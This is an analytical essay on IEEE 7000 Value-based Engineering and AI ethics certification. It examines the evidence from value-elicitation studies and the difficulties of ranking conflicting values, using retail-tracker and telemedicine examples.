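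The officials report no certification, and none seems to have followed. As far as the public record goes, the city has not met its goal. (The participants they describe were also all experts from the city, so residents would be the obvious people to ask next.)

It isn't clear what would meet this goal. The 2021 mark doesn't, because it concerned another system and other criteria. If one official passed the Austrian Standards exam, the city could truthfully say that it had a certification based on the standard, but this would provide no information about mein.wien. The goal makes most sense as a certificate of process conformity for the portal, and a certifier would need an agreed way to audit the five processes before issuing one.

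### Grades instead of a pass mark

The IEEE Standards Association has since worked with three European organizations on a successor of sorts, the Joint Specification V1.0 for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. Its partners were the German technology association VDE, Positive AI, and the French research institute IRT SystemX. The specification combines CertifAIEd with the frameworks of VDE and Positive AI.

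The specification's six principles cover human control of the system, its safety and reliability, the handling of personal data, transparency, the fair treatment of different groups, and effects on society and the environment. They match the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, except that accountability no longer has its own heading. Accountability was the only suite the Vienna panel used.

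Its designers want to replace a simple pass or fail with grades, as the basis for a future "AI Trust" label. This could help a good deal with value priorities, because under pass or fail, a tracker that protects privacy extremely well but is hard to understand can get the same result as one that is easy to understand but only just protects privacy. With separate grades, a buyer could see whether the maker had favoured privacy or ease of understanding and choose according to her own priorities. Jean-Philippe Faure, who led the project, also says the approach addresses "the dependencies between the principles", though the announcement does not explain how an assessor should handle a conflict between them.

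The partners have contributed the text to IEEE's P8000 working group, which is to turn it into a standard. MISSION KI, a German national initiative, has already used it in developing its own quality and testing standards for AI. Until the label exists, nobody can say whether buyers will look at the six grades or only check for the label.

The certificates differ as follows:

| Certificate or label | What it covers | What it attests | What it leaves open about value priorities |
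|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd mark | A product | A certifier found that the product met the criteria in the chosen suites. | How the maker ranked its values, and how it treated values outside those suites |
| "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo | A product | A licensed assessor carried out a basic review. | The same, and whether the product would pass full certification |
| CertifAIEd professional certificate | A person | The holder passed an exam on IEEE's framework. | Everything about any particular product |
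| VBE Ambassador (Austrian Standards) | A person | The holder passed an exam on the international edition of IEEE 7000. | Whether anyone followed the process for a product, and how well |
| Conformity with IEEE 7000 | A process | The organization carried out the required steps for a named product. | Whether the resulting ranking is acceptable |
| AI Trust label (planned) | A product | The product earned certain grades on six principles. | Which principle should win when two conflict |

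### Minimum levels for four values

For the most part, the CertifAIEd criteria cover four values separately and do not cover how a maker ranks them. The transparency suite contains two clear exceptions. Organizations must put transparency above their concern about legal exposure, and their lawyers should commit to this in advance. Organizations must also put transparency above protecting trade secrets. The maker does not choose these priorities, and many companies would find them uncomfortable. But both priorities put a value above the company's own interests, which is easier to justify in general than putting one customer's privacy above another's quick service.

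Minimum levels can still be useful, as the care-robot maker's four possible priorities show. The robot that secretly films residents would presumably fail on privacy, and the one that answers one ethnic group first would fail on bias, though the law forbids both anyway. The robot that tells residents with dementia that it missed them is a better test of these levels, because a conforming IEEE 7000 process might let it through. IEEE's experts list "attempts to deceive or manipulate humans in any way" among the obstacles to transparency, so an assessor who applied that suite would have good grounds to object, even if nobody at the maker's workshop had.

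The robot that replaces the evening round would probably pass, because no suite covers human contact. The nearest requirement is that users can opt out, and IEEE's examples include speaking to a human operator. A resident would be better off if she could ask for a nurse instead, but the home might satisfy an assessor by giving her a telephone number.

Makers can still choose which values to favor above the minimum. One company could score 5 on privacy and 3 on transparency, its competitor could score the reverse, and both would earn the same mark, just as the two telemedicine firms could both conform to IEEE 7000 with opposite rankings. But if the assessment covered both suites, a buyer of a CertifAIEd product would know that neither company had let either value fall below a level that outside experts had set.

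The suites can also conflict. One transparency requirement is to log the system's behaviour "for every input" and regularly send the logs to a central server for audit. In the fashion shop, the inputs are customers' positions. A retailer that deleted each position as soon as an assistant arrived would protect privacy but break this requirement, while one that kept everything would create the permanent record of movements that customers feared. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Privacy* (2022) recognizes that human oversight can itself put privacy at risk, but it doesn't rank the two suites. A sensible assessor would look for a compromise, such as logs that don't identify anyone, but another assessor might settle the matter differently. The bias suite similarly acknowledges that ethical requirements have to be balanced against one another, and it leaves this to the designers.

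Some values also have no suite. The Vienna panel considered 26 values but had only four suites to choose from, and it used one. If it had found a serious risk to dignity, it would have had to look for relevant criteria in a suite about something else. VBE's supporters have always made this complaint about lists, and here it seems justified. The nine experts who wrote the accountability criteria, however able, could not know what one shop's customers would care about.

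CertifAIEd has no score for helpfulness, for example, so an assessor could require a minimum level of privacy but not a minimum level of service. The safest way for the retailer to do well on the privacy criteria would be to track nobody, and the result would not take into account the customer waiting for an assistant.

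## Does the elicitation find the values that matter?

An assessor with a fixed list of criteria would never have scored the fashion shop's tracker on helpfulness. VBE's designers expect their three ethical questions to bring out values like that. As evidence, they report that each stakeholder identified 16 to 19 values on average across three case studies. In one of those cases, a Viennese telemedicine start-up, participants found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report "10 times more value harm detection" than in ordinary development.

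All three figures trace back to classroom exercises at WU Vienna. We can learn something about elicitation from these, but less than it appears from the figures.

### Seventy-one students and three products

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, compared the three ethical questions with a product roadmap, a company's plan for adding features to a product over time. Over two semesters, 71 master's students in information systems each worked on one of three products. Twelve took an app for bike couriers who deliver restaurant food, 24 took a smart teddy bear for young children, and 35 took the telemedicine platform, working in 18 teams.

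Every student did both tasks in the same order. They first had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a roadmap based on technological developments, competitors and what they presumed users needed. Several weeks later they had six hours on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. They then considered the same product again, writing down benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and personal maxims at stake. Coders sorted more than 2,000 ideas into categories. If a student repeated an idea, it counted only the first time.

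| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Ethical questions (new ideas only) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value (social, technical, economic and so on) | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The question about consequences produced the most value ideas, averaging 9.3, compared with 5.9 for the question about character and 2.5 for the one about duties. But 44 of the 47 virtues named came from the character question, so a team that asked only about benefits and harms would have missed most of them. Technical values, such as IT security and ease of use, made up about 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps, compared with 5% of those from the ethical questions. About half the ideas from the ethical questions concerned individuals, for example their free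 time or their control over their own affairs.

Students who had learned to ask these questions thought much more about people and much less about features. There is little reason to doubt this, since the difference is large and similar for all three products.

It is much less clear that the philosophy made the difference. Students were explicitly asked for harms in the ethical task but not in the roadmap task. A company might identify many harms by adding the question "What could go wrong, and for whom?" to its roadmap template. No group of students received that question, so nobody knows how many of the ten harms it would have produced. Bednar and Spiekermann defend the roadmap as a baseline because companies use it, and they cite a survey in which 89% of product managers listed maintaining one among their activities. That makes it a good baseline for deciding whether companies should add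 something to their roadmaps, but not much help in deciding whether they should add the ethical task.

The fixed order of the tasks is another problem, and Bednar and Spiekermann urge caution because of it. Students had spent weeks with the product before they reached the ethical questions. Leaving out repeated ideas understates how many values the ethical task produced, but it may overstate their originality. A value scored as original if few other people working on the same product named it, and students who had already listed the obvious values in their roadmaps could only add to their score with rarer ones. Students also earned credit for both tasks and later took an exam on them, which gave them a strong incentive to list many values.

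### Where the three figures come from

The range of 16 to 19 values matches the published averages of 16.1 for the teddy bear, 18.9 for telemedicine and 19.4 for the courier app. But the "stakeholders" were students. The telemedicine figure is also an average per team and leaves out values the students had already named in their roadmaps.

The claim of "10 times more" harms is harder to defend. The published study found an average of ten harms against none, so a ratio can't be calculated. Spiekermann and Winkler cite a 2021 working paper, which may have counted differently. "Ten against none" is the better figure to use, though only one of the two tasks asked for harms.

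The 54 violations and 63 positive values are among several counts from the same telemedicine exercise. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann-Hoff, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) is the original account of the exercise.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 467 | Potential effects on values, 214 of them negative and 253 positive | Spiekermann-Hoff |
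| 177 | Harms that the ethical questions brought out, added up over 18 teams | Bednar and Spiekermann |
| 117 | 54 unique violations plus 63 positive values | Spiekermann and Winkler |
| 93 | Unique values | Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues |
| 14 | Clusters, each around one core value | Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues |

These counts don't necessarily contradict one another, because remarks, harms and values are different units. But an auditor who reads in a Value Register that the team "identified 467 value potentials" learns very little unless she knows what the team counted.

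The coding also matters, because a Value Lead has to do the same job in a company. Two coders labelled the students' ideas independently, and Bednar and Spiekermann measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for the courier app and 0.69 for the teddy bear. That is respectable for material like this, but the coders still quite often gave the same idea different labels, even though they used the same list of categories. They then resolved their disagreements by discussion, which isn't possible in a company with only one Value Lead.

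### What the students missed, and what they ignored

A longer list of values is better only if it contains the ones that matter. The study accidentally tests this, because most people would accept that the environment matters when a company designs a physical toy or a delivery service. The students found only one environmental value, a greener city in which bikes replace motor vehicles. They did not think of the waste from putting electronics in a teddy bear, or of the emissions from the AI functions they had proposed. Bednar and Spiekermann call this "a meagre result" and don't know whether their instructions or the choice of theories caused it.

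IEEE 7000 has a partial remedy for values that the workshop misses, since one of its seven criteria for ranking values is that "the environment is maximally preserved". But executives rank the clusters that the Value Lead gives them, so if nobody raised the environment in the workshop, somebody at the ranking stage has to notice that it is missing.

Another, perhaps more serious, shortcoming is that people can identify a harm and the value at stake, then carry on as if they had not. In her doctoral dissertation, Bednar observed that participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves, which she interprets as a bias towards innovation. An auditor would still find the harms in the register and might well count them as evidence of care.

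This matters most when the team considers whether to build the product at all. The students had not invested money in the teddy bear and would not lose their jobs if it never went on sale. A founder has much stronger reasons to disregard a long list of harms.

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann explored the effects and shortcomings of this kind of elicitation. They conclude that teams should use several ethical theories together, because each theory leads people to a different set of values. The figures on virtues support this conclusion. But adding a theory doesn't prevent a team from writing down its objections and then forgetting them.

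### The telemedicine start-up

When the telemedicine company began working with WU Vienna in mid-2018, it had a business plan and a prototype website but no patients. It hoped eventually to train an AI diagnosis tool on patients' answers to its online questionnaire. Its plan covered 12 values, most of them predictable, such as efficiency, convenience, security and privacy.

That autumn the chief executive presented the business to a master's class in innovation management. The students answered the ethical questions in pairs, through an online form, while two value experts supervised. The researchers extracted the 93 values from the students' answers.

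No patients or outside doctors took part. Spiekermann-Hoff and colleagues are open about this and write that the students imagined the stakeholders' perspectives. Spiekermann-Hoff, in the later article, refers to "stakeholder representatives", which most readers would take to mean people with some connection to the stakeholders. So it was a student who worried that patients would lie on video to get a quick sick note. (On that subject, admittedly, students may count as real stakeholders.)

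The researchers had recommended a much wider group, including chronically sick patients, rural doctors, insurers, and doctors who believe in physical contact with patients. They had also assumed that the platform would one day supply 30 to 40% of a recommended specialist's business. A specialist left out of the database could have explained how the omission would affect her practice, perhaps more forcefully than a 24-year-old student.

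Still, the students did well, identifying values such as patience and empathy that one would not expect to find in a start-up's business plan. They saw that people who can reach a doctor at any hour may lose the ability to wait, and that doctors who meet patients only on a screen may start to treat them in a "robotic" way. Trust came up more often than any other value except health, which the researchers left out of the clusters because all the others served it.

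The chief executive then ranked the clusters by arranging them into a story about his business. In the first discussion of priorities, he and the researchers identified equality as the company's main principle. As he put it, "Everyone should have access to a good specialist". He also worked out a strategy based on comfort, in which patients would turn to the company first whenever they felt ill. The researchers recommended a strategy based on doctors' knowledge, but he settled on equality. Spiekermann-Hoff warned that a help desk that treated everyone equally but without rigor might encourage patients to abuse it.

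The executive ranked fairness, empathy and efficiency near the bottom of the 14 clusters. Fairness, empathy and patience were the only clusters made up entirely of harms the platform could cause. The low ranking of two of these three fits Bednar's observation about people who ignore their own warnings, though one executive's choice proves very little. He also told the researchers that making money was not his highest priority, which, together with his low ranking of efficiency, suggests that commercial priorities alone don't explain the result.

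Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that VBE has to start early, because management showed limited readiness to change the company's value mission once it had fixed the business purpose. They accept that organizations can also apply VBE to existing products, but only if they are prepared to invest heavily. This company had not yet treated a patient, and one with customers, contracts and a working system would presumably be harder to change.

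Equality may still be the right choice, since the founders may have had good judgement from the start. But an outsider who saw 93 values in the register, with equality at the top, could not tell whether the 93 had influenced that choice. An easy check would be to have the executives write down their ranking before the workshop. If the later ranking were identical, the auditor could ask which of the stakeholders' concerns they had considered and why none had changed the ranking.

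### Privacy or helpfulness in the fashion shop

The proponents' main evidence that value lists distort elicitation is the fashion-shop comparison of two student groups. The students who read a value list named privacy, while those who visited the shop named "help", which later became "helpfulness". Spiekermann calls this effect priming, meaning that a list steers people towards the values on it.

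The accounts of this exercise don't give the group sizes or explain how students were assigned to groups and how the most important value was chosen. Even large groups would not have helped much, because each group produced one answer, so the comparison has two data points. If each group had an even chance of naming privacy or helpfulness, regardless of what it had read or whom it had met, the list-readers would name privacy and the others helpfulness a quarter of the time by chance.

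A proper test would randomly assign dozens of groups to four conditions: list only, visit only, both, and neither. If the groups with both still named privacy, that would be decent evidence of priming. If they named helpfulness, the visit would matter more than the list, and companies would not need to worry about what their teams had read.

Spiekermann writes that checking the ranking against the law and international agreements ensures that privacy ends up above help, so the group with the list had already named the value that would come first. The visit was still useful, because the retailer would not have learned from any list that customers wanted an assistant more than anything else. VBE starts with stakeholders, who can bring up things that the people who wrote the list never thought of. It uses lists later, to remind people of what they may be giving up without noticing. Two groups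 of students are not enough to show whether that order works better than the reverse.

### Who has tested the method

Spiekermann wrote or co-wrote all of these studies except the dissertation, which her doctoral student wrote. This is common with new methods, since few other people care enough to test them. The researchers were also open about the missing environmental values, the use of students and the fixed order. But they still had to choose the baseline, decide what counted as a value idea and pick the figure to quote in a magazine, and it helps to involve someone who would welcome evidence against the method in each of these choices.

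*A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023) offers a way to assess methods of this kind. It is a doctoral thesis from the same university, with Spiekermann as first examiner, though the second was Ibo van de Poel, whom critics often quote for his doubts about deducing designs from values. The concept would be useful to an independent team, but it doesn't replace an evaluation by one.

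The UNICEF case has an advantage over the classroom because it involves real practitioners. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the platform's chief technology officer thought VBE would change the way a team designs a system by 80 to 85%. This is one person's estimate, given in an interview with the method's designer, and it doesn't measure whether the changes would improve the design.

No team outside this circle seems to have repeated the comparison with roadmaps. The 2025 study of a career-counselling chatbot applied VBE's account of values to real conversations, which is an improvement on imagined ones, but it looked for faults in a running system and did not test whether a workshop would have predicted them.

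Language models make a better test more urgent. A team can now ask a model to play all 20 of the telemedicine company's stakeholders and get several hundred values in a few minutes. Some of them might be very good, but a list of 93 values no longer takes a class of students to produce, so its length is even weaker evidence that anybody listened to a patient.

### Scoring the lists against what happened

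The obvious way to test whether elicitation finds the values that matter is to wait and see which harms occur after launch. Researchers could take a few dozen products shortly before launch and randomly assign teams to one of three tasks of equal length. Some would answer VBE's questions, some would read a published list of values, and some would write down what could go wrong and for whom. The researchers would then seal the teams' lists, because a company that saw a harm on one might prevent it, making a correct warning look like a mistake.

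After a year or two, people who had not seen the lists would record the harms that had occurred. They would need to interview users, former users and people like the customers without smartphones who were served slowly, since many harms never lead to a complaint. They could then calculate what share of the serious harms each team had foreseen and what share of its warnings had come true.

In an invented example, ten serious harms come to light. The VBE team had listed 40 entries and foreseen eight of the ten harms, while the team with the plain question had listed 15 and foreseen seven. VBE would have won easily by the measures in the published studies. By the number of serious harms foreseen, it would have been ahead by one, with 25 more entries for somebody to read. The extra reading might still be worthwhile if the additional harm was a child's injury.

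A simpler study would repeat the telemedicine exercise with patients and doctors and compare their values with the students' 93. If the two lists were nearly the same, companies could do much less recruiting. If the students' list lacked the patients' main concern, that would cast doubt on any register that a team had filled by imagining stakeholders' values.

Some of the data for a first attempt may already exist. The courier app was modelled on Foodora. To show that the case was morally important, Bednar and Spiekermann mention that the company later made the news for its tough policies and low hourly wages, and they cite an Australian investigation from July 2018 into its punishment of injured riders. The students had worked on the app a year before the telemedicine class, so probably in 2017, and had listed 121 possible harms. Comparing their lists with the news reports could show how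 many of the students had predicted these problems.

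## Can a ranking of values show that conflicts are settled acceptably?

An organization that has identified the values at stake still has to decide what to do when they conflict. Its main guide is the ranking of core value clusters. The UNICEF case had ten of these clusters, built from 56 values that stakeholders had named.

A fashion retailer might rank privacy first and helpfulness second to settle a conflict over its location tracker. Whether the ranking settles it depends on what the retailer must do when privacy ranks first, and on how several people's priorities were combined into one list.

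### How an organization ranks its values

Spiekermann and Winkler have the participants rank the clusters by importance to the organization, whereas ISO/IEC/IEEE refer to importance to the system. The two rankings can differ. For example, sales assistants' freedom to choose which customer to approach may matter little to the retailer's business but a great deal to how the tracker affects people's working day.

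Seven criteria guide the ranking. The table paraphrases them and applies each to the shop.

| Criterion | Type | Which comes first, privacy or helpfulness? |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and causes no unnecessary harm. | Ethical test | Either order could pass. |
| The organization does not treat people merely as a means. | Ethical test | Either order could pass, unless the tracker exists to sell customers' data. |
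| Leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own personal maxims. | Ethical test, by the leaders' own standards | It depends on the leader. |
| The organization keeps to its stated ethical principles, if it has any. | The organization's own commitments | Privacy, if the retailer has promised it. |
| The organization can commit to the priorities in its business mission. | The organization's own commitments | Probably helpfulness, if the shop competes on service. |
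| The organization preserves the environment as far as possible. | Ethical test | No help. |
| The organization considers existing ethical guidelines. | Outside guidance | Probably privacy, one of the five values most widely accepted in published lists. |

The ethical tests are better at excluding bad products than at ranking two good values. The criteria that do favour an order can disagree, as the business mission and the guidelines probably do in the shop. Spiekermann and Winkler don't rank the criteria, so the retailer has to weigh them against one another, which is the sort of problem it was using them to solve.

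The criteria also differ a lot in strictness. Some are easy to meet, since a company with no stated principles cannot break them, and one that has read the guidelines has arguably "considered" them. But the environmental criterion includes the word "maximally". Taken literally, it would override everything else on the list, and the retailer could hardly justify running an app at all. Presumably nobody reads it that way, but an auditor would have to guess how much weaker a requirement the company had in mind.

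If the shop's stakeholders rank helpfulness first, the later check against the law and international guidelines can move privacy up, because data-protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect personal data. Spiekermann and Winkler write that privacy "might be ranked before helpfulness", or at least high enough for the system to comply.

Ranking privacy first does not ensure that a company complies with the law. A retailer that ranks it first may neither get proper consent nor delete its data promptly, while one that ranks it second may do both. The law sets requirements for handling personal data, and a company can meet them without believing that privacy matters more than good service. The legal check can correct the ranking, but it is the requirements the team writes afterwards that protect the customer.

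### Ranking without trade-offs

Spiekermann and Winkler also claim that core values "will not be treated as trade-offs", because the organization ranks them instead of pitting them against each other. That is hard to accept as it stands, since two values can conflict in the same design whether or not they are ranked. In the earlier account of the method, Spiekermann-Hoff concedes that values sometimes contradict each other and that engineers then have to make a trade-off by ranking one above the other.

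The claim rests partly on Scheler's scale of higher and lower values. On his view, a person who chooses a higher value over a lower one is acting well rather than making a trade-off. A value is higher if it lasts longer, satisfies people more deeply, can be shared without being divided, depends less on the particular thing that carries it, and is worth having for its own sake.

Spiekermann-Hoff applies this to the telemedicine start-up. Doctors show collegial respect when they personally recommend one another, and a database of specialists would replace some of that respect with efficiency. Respect is the higher value because, unlike efficiency, it doesn't prompt the question of what it is good for. The company would therefore be making a mistake if it sacrificed respect for efficiency.

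The same test gives a less certain answer in the shop. People want an assistant's help to find a coat, which suggests that helpfulness is the lower value. But they also want privacy partly for the sake of other things, such as keeping burglars from learning when they are out. And even with a clear hierarchy, the telemedicine company would not know how much efficiency to give up. If the database saved patients weeks of waiting and made recommendations only slightly less personal, it would be odd to reject it because respect ranks higher. Practitioners of value sensitive design instead describe such cases as tensions between values and look for a balance that keeps both intact.

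The airport scanners that passengers found invasive support the claim rather better. Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, recalls that airports seemed for a while to face a choice between privacy and security. Then one manufacturer showed passengers as stick figures instead of in intimate detail. People still had to raise their hands as if under arrest, and at least one European competitor removed that indignity too. A team that had accepted the conflict and chosen between privacy and security might never have looked for either design.

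But the scanners also had to find weapons. Spiekermann cites a 2015 Politico report that the US airport security agency had missed fake weapons and explosives in 96% of covert tests. The stick figure resolved the conflict over what staff could see, but it could not provide the security that passengers had been asked to give up their privacy for.

Other inventions only make a conflict smaller. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a dam, which would have destroyed its tidal habitat. They eventually built a barrier that normally stays open and closes when a storm threatens. The barrier gave people somewhat less safety than a dam would have and did somewhat more damage to nature than higher dikes would have, so somebody had to decide that the compromise was worth making.

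Looking for a design that serves both values is good advice for an engineer, but an auditor needs to know what the team did about the conflicts that remained after that search.

### What first place leaves open

Suppose the retailer must choose between two designs. Design A tracks customers throughout their visit, so an assistant can walk straight to anyone who presses the help button. Design B uses a customer's location only after she has asked for help and agreed to share it, which is slower and sometimes fails. In this invented example, the team scores both designs from 0 to 1 on each value, multiplies each score by that value's weight, and adds the results. If privacy has a weight of 0.55 and helpfulness 0.45, and design A scores 0.3 on privacy and 0.9 on helpfulness, its total is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.57.

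| Design | Privacy | Helpfulness | Total if privacy weighs 0.55 | Total if privacy weighs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.57** | 0.42 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.52 | **0.62** |

Privacy ranks first whether its weight is 0.55 or 0.8, because any weight above 0.5 puts it ahead of helpfulness. But design A wins at 0.55 and design B wins at 0.8. Design B scores 0.4 higher on privacy and design A scores 0.6 higher on helpfulness, so B wins only if privacy counts for more than 1.5 times as much as helpfulness, which means a privacy weight above 0.6.

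Two honest retailers could therefore both rank privacy first and build very different trackers. A customer who read "privacy first" in a retailer's public value statement could not tell whether the shop would track her from the moment she walked in.

The longer the list, the less a ranking restricts the weights. The first of two values must have more than half the weight, while the first of 14, as in the telemedicine case, needs only slightly more than a fourteenth, or about 7%. The chief executive put equality first, but the other 13 clusters together could still outweigh it almost every time.

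Stating the weights would help, but only if the team also said what the scores mean. Suppose the team decides it scored helpfulness too generously and halves both designs' helpfulness scores. It still thinks privacy matters as much as before and keeps that weight at 0.55, but design A's overall score falls to 0.37 and design B's to 0.45, so B now wins.

The ranking can also be understood as the order in which the team addresses values in the design. A team that starts with privacy may decide never to store customers' positions, then make the service as good as it can within that limit. One that starts with helpfulness may build a central tracking system and add a consent notice later. The order could make a real difference to the product, since early decisions are hard to reverse. However, neither team has to say how much service it would give up for how much privacy.

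### Strict priority

The retailer could avoid weights by giving privacy strict, or lexical, priority over helpfulness. The team would choose the design with the best privacy score and consider helpfulness only to break a tie. Design B would then beat design A, and anyone with the scores and the ranking would get the same answer.

If lower-ranked values only break ties, a design that scored 0.71 on privacy and zero on helpfulness would beat design B, and a design that tracked nobody would presumably beat every other design. Exact ties are rare, so the second value on the list would hardly ever affect a decision, and the fourteenth would have practically no effect.

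Rawls gave his principles of justice a lexical order and saw this danger. He thought that such an order works only if the earlier principles make limited demands that people can meet, because otherwise the later ones never apply. A retailer could follow his example by deciding how much privacy is enough. Privacy would still rank first, but the choice of design would depend on that minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, design A fails and the retailer builds design B. If it is 0.25, both designs pass, and the retailer can choose design A for its better service.

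Spiekermann comes close to this view when she describes the values on published lists, including privacy, as "hygiene factors" for any system on the market. By this she means that these values make a system good enough to sell, but not especially ethical or valuable. On this view, the retailer has to protect privacy well enough and can then make helpfulness the purpose of the product, without deciding which matters more. That probably matches what most people think about the shop better than either ranking does.

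Minimum levels can also give odd results. If the minimum for privacy is 0.5, a design with 0.49 on privacy and 0.95 on helpfulness loses to design B, which is less than a third as helpful. We should want this rigidity when the minimum stands for a serious duty, such as not filming people in fitting rooms, but the team may have good grounds for an exception when the minimum is an arbitrary round number.

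### Three groups that cannot agree

So far the retailer has only had to apply one ranking. But the method involves several groups, and their rankings may not combine into one. Suppose the retailer consults three groups about privacy, helpfulness and staff autonomy (shop assistants deciding for themselves whom to approach).

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Helpfulness | Privacy | Staff autonomy |
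| Staff | Staff autonomy | Helpfulness | Privacy |
| Privacy advocates | Privacy | Staff autonomy | Helpfulness |

Shoppers and staff both put helpfulness above privacy. Shoppers and privacy advocates put privacy above staff autonomy. Staff and privacy advocates put staff autonomy above helpfulness. Each value loses to another by two groups to one, so there is no majority ranking, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

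The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in the eighteenth century. If the groups first vote on two of the values and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever runs the meeting can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes. Awarding points for first, second and third place gives all three values the same total. But if the retailer had invited a second group of shoppers with the same ranking as the first, helpfulness would have won on points.

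In the middle of the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. One would like a method of combining people's rankings to meet these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
- If everybody puts one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
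- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow showed that with three or more options, no method can always meet all of them.

Engineers disagree about how far Arrow's theorem affects their work. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design*, some researchers apply the theorem to every problem with several criteria or several decision-makers, while others think that combining criteria is a different kind of problem from combining people's preferences. Jacobs, Osseweijer and van de Poel argue that the theorem affects design decisions through both people's preferences and the performance of designs.

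The shop's three groups show how conflicting preferences can produce a circular ranking, but comparing performance can produce one too, even if the retailer decides alone. This can happen if she compares three designs and knows only which is better on privacy, which on helpfulness and which on staff autonomy. Scores and weights resolve this by adding information about how much better each design is, but she then has to defend the numbers.

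This example doesn't show that consultations usually end in a circle. If three groups each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, they would produce a circle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Real groups don't choose at random, and they can change their minds. If the staff listened to the privacy advocates and moved privacy above helpfulness, privacy would beat both other values. That would be a good result for the open discussion that VBE recommends, and the retailer should record it.

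If the groups don't change their rankings, management can end the circle by setting the order as helpfulness, privacy, staff autonomy. This overrules two of the three groups, who wanted staff autonomy above helpfulness, but any other order would also have overruled a majority on some pair of values. A company where management's ranking always prevails doesn't meet Arrow's condition against a single decider.

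That is a normal way to run a company, but managers who do it cannot justify the order by saying that the stakeholders chose it. They have to give reasons for it, as Daniels's accountability for reasonableness would also require. A certificate that recorded only that the retailer had consulted all three groups and then approved a ranking would be accurate but would omit that most of them objected to part of the ranking.

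### Thresholds and context

The method's defenders reply, with good reason, that nobody meant the ranking to settle a design on its own. The thresholds in the EVRs also determine much of the design. If a design meets every threshold in the location tracker's register, the order of the values hardly matters. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect the standard to help organizations choose between designs "according to value priorities", and with thresholds an outsider could check whether they had done so.

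However, the team now makes the trade-off when it sets the thresholds. If the retailer wants 99% of customers to understand the consent notice, it may need a longer one, and some people will give up before they reach the help button. The retailer can also rank privacy first and still require that only half its customers understand the notice, while demanding near-perfect service. Agreeing on the minimum levels with stakeholders would make this harder. An auditor should compare the thresholds with the ranking and, above all, find out which threshold the team lowered when it couldn't meet both.

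Defenders can also reply that values conflict in particular situations, and that people who know the situation can settle the conflict without a general rule. Spiekermann-Hoff gives the example of a household robot programmed always to tell the truth. The family is hiding a political dissident from an oppressive regime, and when the police come to the door, the robot tells them where he is. Somebody who understood the situation would have protected him, and could still think that honesty usually matters more than almost anything else a robot does. VBE ranks values for one system in a known context, so it doesn't need an order that holds everywhere.

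A single product is still used in many situations. Most customers who have refused tracking are just browsing and should be left alone. If one of them collapsed behind a clothes rail, nearly everybody would want the staff to find her, whatever she had chosen in the app. A strict ranking can't handle both cases, because putting privacy first would stop the system from locating her, and putting helpfulness first would mean tracking ordinary shoppers who had refused.

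Some conflicts may have no right answer. Many philosophers think that two options can each be better in some important way, even though neither is better overall and the two are not exactly equal. If designs A and B were exactly equal, a slightly larger help button on design A should make it the better choice, but few people torn between them would feel that it did. In such a conflict, two retailers could make different choices that are both acceptable, much as Rawls allowed for a range of just outcomes.

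If a company judges each case by its context, it can call any convenient decision contextual. Courts have a similar problem, and they deal with it partly by publishing reasons that judges must consider in later cases. If the retailer lets staff locate a customer who has collapsed, it should record what made that case special. Otherwise, someone may later cite it as a precedent for locating customers who seem likely to buy something.

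### What a record of priorities should contain

An auditor who wants to know how a company settles conflicts therefore needs more than an ordered list. For the location tracker, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the order | Every design must meet the privacy thresholds. Among those that do, the team chooses the most helpful. | Whether the team applied the rule to the designs it compared |
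| Thresholds | Nine out of ten older customers understand the notice. An assistant arrives within two minutes in nine out of ten calls. | When the team set each number, and whether it lowered any of them after a test |
| Rejected designs | Design A, which followed every customer throughout the visit. | Whether the retailer considered a serious alternative |
| Exceptions | In a medical emergency, staff may locate a customer who has refused tracking. | How often staff used the exception, and for what |
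| Reasons | Customers wanted quick service, but many did not realize that the app could record a whole visit. | Whether the reason fits what people said at the workshop |
| Dissent | Staff ranked their autonomy first and objected to following the app's calls. | Each group's own ranking, from before management decided |
| Review | After six months, or before any new use of the location data. | Whether the review took place |

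The dissent entry would reveal a circle like the one in the shop, but it has to contain each group's full ranking. A note that "stakeholders expressed a range of views" could describe a circle, a near-unanimous vote or almost anything in between. Individual employees might reasonably want the retailer to leave out their names.

The review entry matters because priorities go out of date. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) object in *Value Change and Technological Design* that design methods tend to fix the relevant values and their meaning at one point in the process. Sustainability, for example, became a core value in energy technology design only in the wake of the energy transition. VBE does better than many methods here because it requires feedback on the priorities after launch, but a review date makes it much easier to check whether anyone asked for that feedback.

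An auditor can test such a record by giving it to a few people who took no part in the project, along with two or three designs that the team compared, and asking which one the retailer should have chosen. If they all name the design that the retailer built, the priorities are clear enough to guide a decision. If they split evenly, the decision depended on something that nobody wrote down.

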